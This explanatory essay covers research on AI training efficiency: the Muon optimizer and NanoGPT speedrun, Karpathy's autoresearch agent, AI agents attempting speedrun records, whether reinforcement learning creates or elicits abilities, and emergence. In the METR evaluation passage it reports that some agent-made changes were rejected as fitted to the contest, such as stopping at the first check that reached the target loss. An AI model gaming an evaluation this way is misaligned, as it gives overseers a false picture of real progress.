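G, the matrix of proposed changes averaged over recent steps, can be written as U S Vᵀ, where U and V describe the directions of change and S holds their strengths. Muon discards S and applies roughly U Vᵀ. If three directions had strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1, each would end up with a strength near 1. One suggestion is that the weak directions carry rarer patterns that the model would otherwise learn slowly. Separating the matrix exactly would take too long, so Muon applies a fast approximate formula several times. According to lucaslingle's *AdamW or Muon?*, this generally leaves the strengths between 0.7 and 1.3, which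 is close enough to 1.

Researchers had tried evening out the strengths before Muon, and one earlier version lost to a well-tuned standard optimizer. That version averaged over recent steps after evening out the strengths, whereas Muon averages first and uses a faster calculation. METR reasonably calls the result a breakthrough, though part of its difference from the earlier version is the order of two steps.

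Muon also made later, smaller records possible. *Muon in Modded NanoGPT* (2025), by the contestant Varun Srivastava (varunneal), describes several of them. Contestants adjusted the strength of Muon's updates according to how noisy they were, found a better sequence of formulas for the evening-out step, and used larger batches, which Muon tolerates better than older optimizers do. METR classes the batch-size change as moderate, although it depended partly on Muon. The 1.5-fold figure for deeper ideas is therefore probably too low, because it counts only each idea's immediate effect.

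Paired Head Attention came from trial and error. Its inventor told METR that he spent about three days of a Christmas break trying some 30 ideas, with almost no theory beforehand. Most failed, and this one made training 3.1% faster. This kind of work looks a lot like tuning, but it can produce an invention.

Developers have since used Muon on far larger models, including the Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. The Kimi team found that some parameters grew too large in long runs, and fixed this by adding weight decay. varunneal notes that ordinary weight decay had done more harm than good in the speedrun. PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, now includes Muon, with options for Jordan's version and that of Moonshot, Kimi's developer.

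It's less clear how much Muon saves at that size. Moonshot reported that Muon was worth about twice the compute, while Wen and colleagues measured only a 1.1-fold gain at 1.2 billion parameters. Moonshot has an interest in its own method, but it also risked an expensive training run on Muon, so it probably believed the gain was real.

### Handing the tuning to an AI agent

In March 2026 Karpathy gave this kind of work to an AI agent, in a project he called autoresearch. Kahn (2026) describes three parts in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*: one file the agent can edit, one number it has to improve, and a fixed time limit for each experiment. The file holds 630 lines of code for training a small model. A separate text file contains the agent's instructions on what to try, what to leave alone and when to stop.

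The agent edits the code, trains the model for five minutes and checks its score in bits per byte, which measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen. The score stays comparable even if the agent changes how the model splits text into tokens. If the score improves, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it undoes the change and tries something else. Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* puts the pace at about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight.

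Over two days the agent ran about 700 experiments and found 20 changes worth keeping. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent worked on a 12-layer version of nanochat, and when Karpathy applied all 20 changes to the larger 24-layer version, training time fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. That is only about 0.6% per change on average, but Karpathy had already tuned this code carefully by hand.

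The gain therefore held when the model's depth doubled, which is encouraging, though the 24-layer model is still tiny by commercial standards. Karpathy expects every leading developer to work this way, with many agents tuning small models and the most promising ideas being tested on larger ones. He concedes that this is "a lot more complex at scale" but calls it just engineering. If some gains fade with size, as Muon's may, deciding which ones to test on larger models is also a research problem.

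### Is autoresearch just hyperparameter search?

Critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, a family of automated tuning methods that Google, Microsoft and others have used for years. One such method, Bayesian optimisation, builds a statistical model of how the settings affect the score and uses it to choose the next trial. The critics say that, given a list of settings to vary, such as the learning rate, it would have found most of the agent's improvements much sooner and without a language model.

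The agent's early results give some support to this objection. In one run of 83 experiments, it kept 15 changes, and Garry's List shows that most of them were to hyperparameter settings. Karpathy has said the agent seems to default to something like hyperparameter tuning unless its instructions are more specific.

Karpathy answers that the agent can rewrite any part of the code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up online, rather than being limited to a list. He called neural architecture search, the branch of AutoML that automates model design, "totally useless by comparison". VentureBeat's *Andrej Karpathy's new open source autoresearch lets you run hundreds of AI* reports that the agent caught mistakes he had missed in how the model scaled its attention and in its regularisation (techniques that stop a model from fitting its training data too closely). A conventional tuning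 tool could have fixed these mistakes only if somebody had already suspected the relevant settings.

A second round is better evidence for Karpathy's side. He told the agent to look for ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun, and training time fell again, from 1.80 hours to 1.65. Some of the gain came from new architecture, including the smear gate and the backout connection, which no search over the existing settings would have produced. But the agent had imported these two components, which also appear in Dial's list of changes that human contestants had made.

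The critics seem right about most of what the agent found in the first round, and Karpathy is right about what it can change. No one in the exchange ran the two approaches with the same budget, which would be the obvious way to compare their speed.

### Do AI agents find new ideas?

Several developers' safety policies set thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, so it matters whether agents can do more than adjust settings and borrow parts. By April 2026, four speedrun records were credited to AI systems working with people. One of these systems found that a setting had been ignored in the compiled code for months, which no human had noticed. METR classed all four records as shallow or moderate, and as imported or adapted. It adds that recent human records look much the same, so four cases can't show that agents are less inventive.

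Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) tested novelty more directly. The company ran two agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7, on a separate track of the competition, where contestants try to use the fewest training steps and can change only the optimizer, its settings and the initial parameters. After about 10,000 training runs, the better agent needed 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the best human entry's 2,990. One person had earlier made a similar gain, from 3,325 steps to 3,250, by retuning Muon's hyperparameters, according to a post collected by Backlist.

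In one phase, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check before an agent could test it, and neither agent beat the baseline. The record-setting combination relied heavily on methods that human contestants had published, sometimes only days earlier. Staff also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to restart an agent or move it off a method it kept returning to. The company describes the experiment as a lower bound on what such agents can do.

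METR's July study gave six models up to $10,000 each for processors and model use, starting from record 78. The two oldest, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, found nothing that survived retesting. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. METR estimates that people would have charged $2,500 to $3,750 for the same gains, although the agents spent most of their money on experiments that METR thinks they ran inefficiently.

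The competition's maintainer reviewed the changes and would have accepted about 70% of the ideas, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. His favourite was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that loads training data, which the agent devised after studying its own timing logs. He rejected others as too closely fitted to the contest, such as stopping the run at the first check that reached the target loss.

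More recent systems may do better. In June, Wang (2026) announced that AI work from a group called Recursive had cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.34, a gain of 3%. That is more than twice the average gain for records since the nineteenth, though a large gain doesn't show that the idea behind it was new. The Prime Intellect and METR tests also used models older than Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Most new ideas that people try fail too, as the inventor of Paired Head Attention found, so two agents' failure to find something new doesn't prove that they can't invent.

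### When small gains stop adding up

If two changes fix the same weakness, making both helps little more than making one. Speedrun contestants test each change on top of all the earlier ones, so the speedrun's total already accounts for this overlap, unlike the separate gains that Gundlach and colleagues multiplied. But a component that once helped can start to hurt performance as others are added. Prime Intellect's agents kept adding methods and rarely removed any. When the team had Claude remove components one at a time and retune some of the rest, the record improved by about 20 steps, a third of its eventual lead over the human entry.

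Other gains disappear at larger scale. The speedrun model has 124 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as a large commercial model, and METR warns that tricks that work only at small scale probably won't transfer. Some records also depend on having exactly eight H100 processors. Five-minute experiments may also favor changes that speed up early learning but hold the model back later in a long run. Testing on a bigger model catches some of these failures, but the test gets more expensive as that model approaches the intended size.

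Easy gains also run out, as they already have once in the speedrun. METR estimates that before record 19, when contestants mostly imported known techniques, each 1% improvement cost about $200 of labour. Since then, it has cost about $2,500, or 16 hours of work. Across all the records, invented techniques took roughly eight times as much work per 1% improvement as imported ones.

A standard model of research describes how the cost might keep rising:

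rate of improvement = R × A^(−β)

Here the rate is in per cent per year, R is research effort and A is the efficiency reached so far. If β is 1, the work needed for the next 1% gain doubles each time efficiency doubles, while if β is 0, that work stays constant. METR found that the work needed for a 1% gain stayed about the same as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, which implies a β near 0.

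The hours behind this estimate are uncertain. METR interviewed two contestants, who recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together gained 9.8%. For the other records, it used a language model to guess the hours from the code, then raised the guesses by 58% to match the contestants' memories. Both contestants said that good ideas were getting harder to find but that their tools and intuition had improved, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

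METR doubts that the cost would stay level over a wider range. But people have predicted an end to gains too early before. A commenter under Dial's post recalled the impression that the speedrun had reached its limit after a 15-fold gain in about eight months. Contestants have since more than doubled that gain.

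## Does further training add new abilities or bring out existing ones?

Every model in the speedrun has to reach the same quality, so the competition can't show whether extra training gives an existing model an ability it lacked. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning (RL) to V3-Base, is a better case. Its score on AIME 2024, the school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. RL may have taught the model new mathematics, or V3-Base may already have solved most of these problems occasionally and RL made it solve them reliably. Researchers call the first *creation* of an ability and the second *elicitation*.

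If RL only brings out abilities the base model already has, pretraining limits how far tuning can go, and a company that keeps tuning an old base will eventually reach that limit. If RL can create new abilities, the limit may be much higher or may not exist.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

The dispute is mostly about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero. In each round, the model writes several answers to a problem, and software compares the final number with the known result or runs the program against a set of tests. The software doesn't check the reasoning. Training then makes the better answers more probable and the worse ones less probable. The updated model answers the next problems, so later rounds use answers that the original model might not have written.

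Nobody shows the model a correct solution, so it can learn only from its own attempts. Suppose it gets a problem right 2% of the time and writes eight answers in each round of training. The chance that at least one is right is about 15%, so most rounds teach it nothing about that problem, but training reinforces the occasional success. If the model's chance of getting the problem right is one in a billion, it will almost never produce a success to reinforce.

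This is the basic reason to doubt that RL can add much. It still might, because the model changes from round to round. Practice on easier problems might raise the model's chance of solving a harder one from one in a billion to one in a hundred, and RL could then improve the model on the harder problem.

### Counting successes over many attempts

To find out what a model can do once in a while, researchers let it try many times. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, then

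pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that finds an answer 2% of the time has about a 73% chance (1 − 0.98^64) of finding it at least once in 64 samples, and over a 99% chance in 256 samples.

Researchers don't know p, so they draw n samples, count the number c that are correct, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. If one of four samples is correct, there are six ways to choose two of them, and three of those leave out the correct one, so pass@2 is 50%. A benchmark's score is the average of pass@k over its problems.

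Training can raise a model's average chance of solving a problem at least once in k attempts when k is small, and lower it when k is large. For example, on a test with two problems, a base model might solve each one 2% of the time, while the trained model solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 2%. With 64 attempts, the trained model averages 50% and the base model 73%, because the trained model never solves a problem that the base model occasionally could.

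### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found roughly this in real models, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion, along with RL versions that other groups had already released. On six tests, from GSM8K's school word problems to AIME 2024, they sampled each model 128 to 1,024 times per problem. They also compared models on programming and on mathematics problems with pictures.

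The RL models did better on a single attempt, in some cases by nearly 30 points. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version when each had 128 attempts.

The models solved mostly the same problems before and after RL. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL version solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a block of programming problems for which the paper lists results, the starting model solved 23 and the RL version solved 20, including one that the starting model never solved.

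Lucky guesses could explain some of this. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. When Yue and colleagues removed the AIME problems that the base model could sometimes get right without writing out any reasoning, the pattern was similar on the remaining 18. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest of these. The base model had solved seven, and for five of the six they could judge, at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. For the RL model, this was true of four of six. Luck matters much less in programming, because a random program will hardly ever pass all the tests.

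The team also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves and tested it on 821 new competition problems as training went on.

| RL steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After RL training, the model became more reliable, but the range of problems it could ever solve shrank. This is probably partly because its answers became less varied. Lost variety isn't the whole explanation, since making its output more random helped only a little.

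Yue and colleagues say that base models consistently surpass RL models as k, the number of attempts per problem, grows, but this overstates some of their own results. They trained the same model with six RL algorithms. With 256 attempts on the 821 problems, three of the six versions were slightly ahead of the base model and three were behind. On MATH500, an easier set of competition problems, all six were ahead, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. A fairer summary is that a short RL run left the range of problems the model could solve about the same, and a longer run reduced it.

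This training was inefficient even as a way of eliciting existing abilities. The base model solved 69.1% of the problems within 256 attempts, but the RL version with the best single-attempt score, out of six, solved only 28.1% in one attempt. RL had closed less than a third of the gap between the base model's single-attempt score and its score with 256 attempts.

Distillation gave a different result. A model trained on R1's written solutions scored well above its base model at every k the team tried. R1 is a much stronger model, so its solutions could contain methods the smaller model would never have found by itself.

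### The same gain without training

If RL mainly makes a model's better answers more probable, a different way of sampling from the base model might do the same. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* without changing any parameters.

Their method relies on the fact that answers a base model considers probable are more often right. If p(x) is the probability of a whole answer x, the method aims to sample answers in proportion to

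p(x)^α

with α set to 4. An answer that was twice as probable as another then becomes 16 times as probable.

This method sharpens the probabilities of whole answers, whereas lowering the temperature sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose one opening leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, while another leads to three answers with probability 0.2 each. A lower temperature favours the second opening, because its total of 0.6 is higher. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers favours the first opening, which leads to the most probable single answer, because it gets 0.4², or 0.16, while the second gets 3 × 0.2², or 0.12.

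No one can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du use an approximation. The model drafts 192 tokens, then the program picks a random point in the draft and has the model rewrite everything after it. If the model assigns the new version a higher probability, the program usually keeps it. After ten such attempts, the program adds another 192 tokens and continues. The program never checks whether the answer is correct.

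The table compares this "power sampling" with versions of the same models trained by RL on mathematics problems. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming tasks, and Phi-3.5-mini is a small model from Microsoft.

| Model and test | Base model | Lower temperature | Power sampling | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
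| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

Karan and Du describe power sampling's mathematics results as on par with RL, which is slightly generous, since RL scored three to four points higher with both Qwen models. Power sampling did better in programming, but the RL models hadn't been trained for that. Its better results than RL on Phi-3.5-mini mean little, because RL hardly improved that model's mathematics score and made its programming worse.

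Lowering the temperature alone recovers about two-thirds of RL's gain on MATH500 for the first model and about half for the second, so a large part of what RL appeared to teach was already available from the old parameters. Power sampling, however, generated almost nine times as many tokens as an ordinary answer in the mathematics test. It needs that extra computation for every question, whereas most of RL's extra computation happens once, during training.

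### The 29 problems that training fixed

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked at individual problems that a model could solve only after training. They found 29 GSM8K problems that a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters got wrong when it always chose the most probable next token, but that its RL version got right. They then sampled the base model 64 times on each problem.

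| Attempts | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's pass@k | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

The base model solved all 29 problems at least once, which is good evidence that further training brought out an existing ability. But these problems weren't hard for the base model. The team chose them because the model had failed on one particular attempt, and it succeeded on almost a quarter of random attempts. The result doesn't show what would happen with problems that a base model solves once in a million attempts.

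In a second experiment, Du and colleagues examined what RL had changed inside a general-purpose model of the same size. The model was rewarded only for correct answers placed inside a particular marker. After a short run, its score under this rule rose from 5.0% to 17.5%. When correct answers counted with or without the marker, its score was 27.5% before RL and 30.8% after, so RL had mostly taught the model to present its answers in the required form. The team identified patterns of internal activity that RL had strengthened, many of them related to paragraph breaks and mathematical notation. Adding these patterns to the base model by hand raised its score with the marker required to 19.2%, about as much as RL had.

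Examples in the prompt can produce some of the same improvement as RL. In another of their tests, worked examples raised a base model's GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% that the RL version reached without them. On the harder MATH-500 problems, the examples raised the score from 36.0% to 45.2%, about a third of the gain from RL, which reached 61.4%.

Longer training did more than fix the format. After another 2,000 steps, accuracy with the marker ignored rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which Du and colleagues call a modest genuine gain in reasoning. The gain is statistically borderline, at a little under two standard errors if the test had about 120 questions, the size implied by the error margins they give for their other tests of this model. Even if the gain is real, the training could have brought out an ability the base model already had. Checking this would require sampling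 the base model many times on the newly solved problems, as the team did with the 29.

### Can RL combine old skills into new ones?

Two papers from 2025 make the best-known case that RL can create abilities. In one, *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues argued that prolonged RL lets a model solve some problems that its base model fails even after extensive sampling. Longer training alone can't be enough, since the longer run by Yue and colleagues reduced the range of problems the model could solve. The choice of problems may matter more. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) attributes the gains in *ProRL* to continued training on challenging problems.

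The other paper, *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* by Yuan, Chen and colleagues, is about combining skills. A model may be able to apply a rule f and a rule g separately but fail to apply f to the result of g. Yuan and colleagues reported that RL can teach the combination in an artificial task. The combined skill could be new even though the model already had both parts.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, object that Yuan and colleagues started from a large pretrained model. That model might have learned ways of combining rules from its pretraining text, in which case RL would only have amplified them. A cleaner test needs a task where the researchers know what the model has seen. Two studies from summer 2026 built such tasks and reached different conclusions.

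In the June study, Krishnamurthy and colleagues replaced the numbers 0 to 10 with arbitrary symbols and had a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model do arithmetic that wraps around at 11. In some problems, the model had to find the result of a series of operations, which is easiest to do by working forwards. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number, which is easiest to do by working backwards. The team used problems of two to five steps to teach one model to work only forwards, another only backwards, and a third to do either. Then they applied RL on problems of six to nine steps.

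| Methods taught before RL | Score before RL | Score after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model that knew both methods quickly learned which one suited each kind of problem. On the longer problems, the backwards-only model rose from 38.9% to 96.0% on those that suited its method, but remained at about 12% on the rest. Neither single-method model discovered the method it was missing. RL therefore selected between existing strategies and improved them, and the team saw no new ones.

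They also tested combined skills, using problems in which each part depends on the answer to the one before. RL extended the skill to chains of three to five parts if the earlier examples included two-part chains, but produced no improvement if those examples covered only the individual skills. Krishnamurthy and colleagues say this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues.

### A skill the base model didn't show in 1,024 attempts

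The July study by Abdulsalam and colleagues used an invented language of 20 letters, with rules for replacing a short string with a single letter. For example, "ae" might become "c" and "bc" might become "a". A small transformer was trained from scratch only on chains of single replacements and their reverses. In the RL stage, it had to reduce a long string to one target letter and was rewarded only for ending at the right letter.

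Each solution had to fit within 256 tokens. Solving the harder problems one rule at a time took more than that, so the model needed shortcuts. For example, the two rules above turn "bae" into "bc" and then into "a". A model that writes "bae" → "a" directly has combined two steps into one, something it never saw in pretraining.

On the two hardest groups, with 16 problems each, the base model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts per problem. Its average chance of success per attempt was probably below one in 5,000 on either group, if it had any chance. After RL, the model could solve problems in these groups within 16 attempts. The team could check every step against the rules, so they could also see how the change happened. At first, RL made the single replacements more reliable. Valid shortcuts began to increase after about 5,000 rounds and overtook single replacements at around 12,500. The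 model then reused many of these shortcuts on other problems.

Training only on the model's own successful answers worked faster at first but soon stopped helping. Abdulsalam and colleagues think this is because a successful answer can contain an invalid step that happened to do no harm. Suppose such a step appears in 2 of 4 successes and in 10 of 12 failures. Copying the successes teaches the model to use the step, whereas RL compares the successes with the failures and makes the step less likely.

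The team then repeated the experiment by having Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, simplify logic circuits. They hid the meaning of each symbol and taught the model only to remove one component at a time. On four sets of 40 problems that were too long for this approach, the model rarely succeeded even with 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems in the four sets within 16 attempts. On seven of nine circuits, it also correctly used a shortcut that no one had demonstrated and training had never required.

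With a higher length limit, the base model might have reached some of the same answers by ordinary steps. RL gave it a faster procedure, which let it solve problems it couldn't otherwise solve within the limit. That is still a real addition, much like a lemma that lets a mathematician finish proofs that would otherwise run too long.

The June and July results may be easier to reconcile than they look. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran RL for 500 to 1,000 steps, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the letter task, shortcuts became common only after thousands of rounds, so a shorter run could have missed them. Both teams also found that earlier training has to supply the right material. In the July study, shortcuts emerged reliably only if pretraining contained sustained chains of reductions. A model that saw as many reductions, but more of them in isolation, did much worse.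 RL seems able to build new procedures, but only from parts that earlier training has connected to some extent.

### Where should the line between elicitation and creation go?

Some of this disagreement is about definitions. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a distinction based on what a model can practically produce within a finite budget, such as a number of attempts or an amount of search. Training elicits an ability if it makes something within that range more likely, and creates one if it extends the range. This distinction depends on the effect of training rather than the method used, so fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions can create an ability while reinforcement learning only elicits one.

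The budget is necessary because a language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some tiny probability. Without a budget, the base model would already count as able to do nearly everything, and further training could not, by definition, create new abilities.

Li and Liu also explain why elicitation can look so dramatic. Under RL with a penalty for drifting from the base model, the ideal result is

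new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose correct answers have a total probability of 2% and earn a reward of 1, while all the others earn 0. With β at 0.5, the share of correct answers rises to 13%. With β at 0.1, it rises to 99.8%. A benchmark would show a leap from almost nothing to near perfection, though the model could have produced every one of those answers before.

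If the old probability is zero, the new one is zero too. Between these extremes, Li and Liu describe behaviours behind a "barrier", where the model would have to get through several improbable steps before earning any reward. They expect these cases to need something beyond ordinary reweighting, such as search, tools or feedback on each step. The July experiments suggest that this is too pessimistic. RL that rewarded only the final answer was enough in those experiments, perhaps because each round started from a model that earlier rounds had improved.

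### Problems with the definition

The definition makes the question testable, but the result depends on how researchers set up the test. Allowing many attempts per question (a large k) makes the base model look more capable than it is, because some correct answers will be lucky guesses. On a question with four options, 16 random guesses include the right one 99% of the time. Multiple-choice tests are therefore nearly useless for this purpose, and researchers need to check the reasoning on mathematics tests with short numerical answers.

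Too small a k has the opposite effect. If a model finds an answer once in 10,000 attempts, it has about a 10% chance of finding it in 1,024 and is almost certain to find it in 100,000. The same training could therefore count as creation at 1,024 attempts and elicitation at 100,000. Other test conditions matter too. The July result depends on the 256-token limit, and Du and colleagues nearly doubled a base model's score by putting a few examples in the prompt.

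There is no correct number of attempts to allow, but some claims depend on that number much less than others. A model that solves in 16 attempts a problem its base model fails to solve in 1,024 has probably gained a new ability. One that solves more problems than its base model when both get 64 attempts may only have become more reliable. Evaluators should also compare the models problem by problem, because the average can stay the same if the tuned model solves new problems but fails others that the base model solved.

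Bringing out existing abilities can be valuable too. A correct answer among 256 is of little use to someone who can't tell which one it is, and in long tasks reliability alone can determine what a system can do.

The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. The RL models in these experiments have at most 32 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-V3, and most of the tests are mathematics problems or artificial puzzles. The run in which Yue and colleagues saw the range of problems the model could solve shrink lasted 450 steps, while R1-Zero's training lasted 10,400. Nearly all the experiments reward a single written answer. A model that works as an agent can run a program, read the error message and try something else, so it gets information that isn't in its parameters. Yue and colleagues suggest that RL in such settings might add abilities the base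 model lacks.

Outsiders can't easily check this for the leading commercial models, because the test requires many samples from the base model.

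## When does steady improvement become a change in kind?

A model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts may have the same underlying ability as one that solves it in 99%, but most people could use only the second. A large enough difference in degree can therefore look like a difference in kind. The classic defence of this idea is the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". He accepted that the same basic laws govern all matter, but argued that large collections of particles have properties, such as the regular structure of a crystal, that nobody could in practice work out from those laws alone.

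Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, applied the idea in 2022 to machine learning, where it is usually called *emergence*. Emergence is a qualitative change in behaviour that results from a change in quantity, such as more compute. It can be sharp or gradual. A little uranium does nothing special, but a larger amount packed tightly together suddenly starts a chain reaction. As a population grows, fewer people have to farm and more can specialise, but this change takes generations.

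### Abilities that smaller models lacked

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) used a narrower definition in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while the largest did much better.

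Some training techniques also worked only in large models. Fine-tuning on tasks written as instructions improved a model with 68 billion parameters but made models with 8 billion or fewer worse.

A model's failure doesn't always call for a new method. Given one worked example, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected the architecture or the next-token training objective, and suggested a network that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance using the same general approach as GPT-3.

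An ability doesn't always appear at the same scale. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better data and differences in design may explain this. Other researchers soon got instruction fine-tuning to work in a model with 11 billion parameters. OpenAI then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback to make a 1.3-billion-parameter model that human raters preferred to much larger ones. Better training, including the post-training that people call tuning, can therefore give smaller models an ability that first appeared through size.

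Another interpretation is that many of these abilities are really one ability. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites Lu and colleagues' conclusion that the abilities result from memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning (the use of examples in the prompt). On this view, a model that gets better at learning from examples would seem to gain many separate skills at once.

### How scoring can produce a jump

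The best-known objection to emergence is that the jumps come from the way researchers mark the answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), start from the fact that loss usually falls smoothly as models grow:

loss per token = (N ÷ c)^α

N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants. Because α is negative, the loss falls as N rises. The chance of getting one token right is then e^(−loss), which also changes smoothly. But a test that demands an exact answer of L tokens gives credit only if all of them are right:

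accuracy ≈ (chance of getting one token right)^L

The table applies this to an answer of ten tokens.

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 65% | 3.5 | 1.3% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |

With each row, the first column rises by 15 points and the number of wrong tokens falls by 1.5. In the last column, almost all the improvement comes in the final step. A small test makes this jump look even sharper, because on 100 questions the first model would have about a 91% chance of scoring zero and seeming to lack the ability altogether.

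Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether apparent jumps in ability depend on how answers are scored. They gave two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems to four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. When answers had four or five digits, exact scoring showed a jump in performance as the models grew. When the team instead counted the edits needed to correct each answer, the same outputs improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance under exact scoring. The team also created an apparent jump on purpose, using a network for recognising handwritten digits. The network improved smoothly as it grew, but seemed to improve suddenly if success meant getting several digits right in a row.

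They also examined published claims from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two measures, exact matching and multiple-choice grading. That percentage is less striking if most of the tasks use one of those two measures.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss improved in small models while the headline score stayed near chance. But they thought scoring did not fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a long answer to be right throughout. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple choice is all-or-nothing too, since a model gets no credit until it gives the right option the highest probability. They rescored several tasks for Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's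 probabilities are from the truth, and the jumps disappeared.

They conclude only that some of the claimed emergent abilities of language models are artefacts of measurement, which is more modest than their title suggests. They don't claim that language models can't have such abilities. A smoother measure also isn't always more faithful. For example, if a model answers 3,418 when the sum is 8,418, counting wrong digits records only one error, although the answer is off by 5,000.

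### When the threshold is real

All-or-nothing scoring often matches what people need, even though it may distort the trend. Someone adding up a bill wants the exact total, and a program with one wrong line may not run. The formula that attributes a benchmark jump to the scoring method can therefore also explain why a small gain suddenly makes a model useful.

This matters most when a model works as an agent and has to complete many steps in a row. If each step succeeds with probability p and one failure ruins the task, the chance of finishing n steps is p^n.

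| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

On a test of single steps, the second model is less than one percentage point better. On a 100-step task, it usually succeeds where the first usually fails. The first model can manage about 69 steps before its chance of success falls to one half, and the second can manage about 693. Making a tenth as many errors allows tasks ten times as long. (METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measures something similar in hours of human work.)

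In this calculation, the length of task a model can manage grows steadily as its error rate falls, and the model goes from almost always failing to reliably succeeding at one task after another. Someone who cares about only one of those tasks will see an abrupt change.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is untrue even for the tokens of one answer. Real errors tend to cluster. Suppose a model never fails on 90% of tasks, but fails at 10% of steps on the rest, which are all of one kind. Its average reliability is 99% per step, yet it finishes 90% of 100-step tasks, not the 37% the formula predicts. Making it more reliable on the other tasks would achieve nothing, because it already completes them all.

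Agents can also notice and repair their mistakes. One that makes an error in 1% of steps but catches nine out of ten errors does about as well as one that is 99.9% reliable per step. But steps may get harder as a task goes on and the agent has more to keep track of, so reliability measured on short tasks can be too optimistic for long ones. Measuring success on whole tasks is safer than calculating it from single-step reliability.

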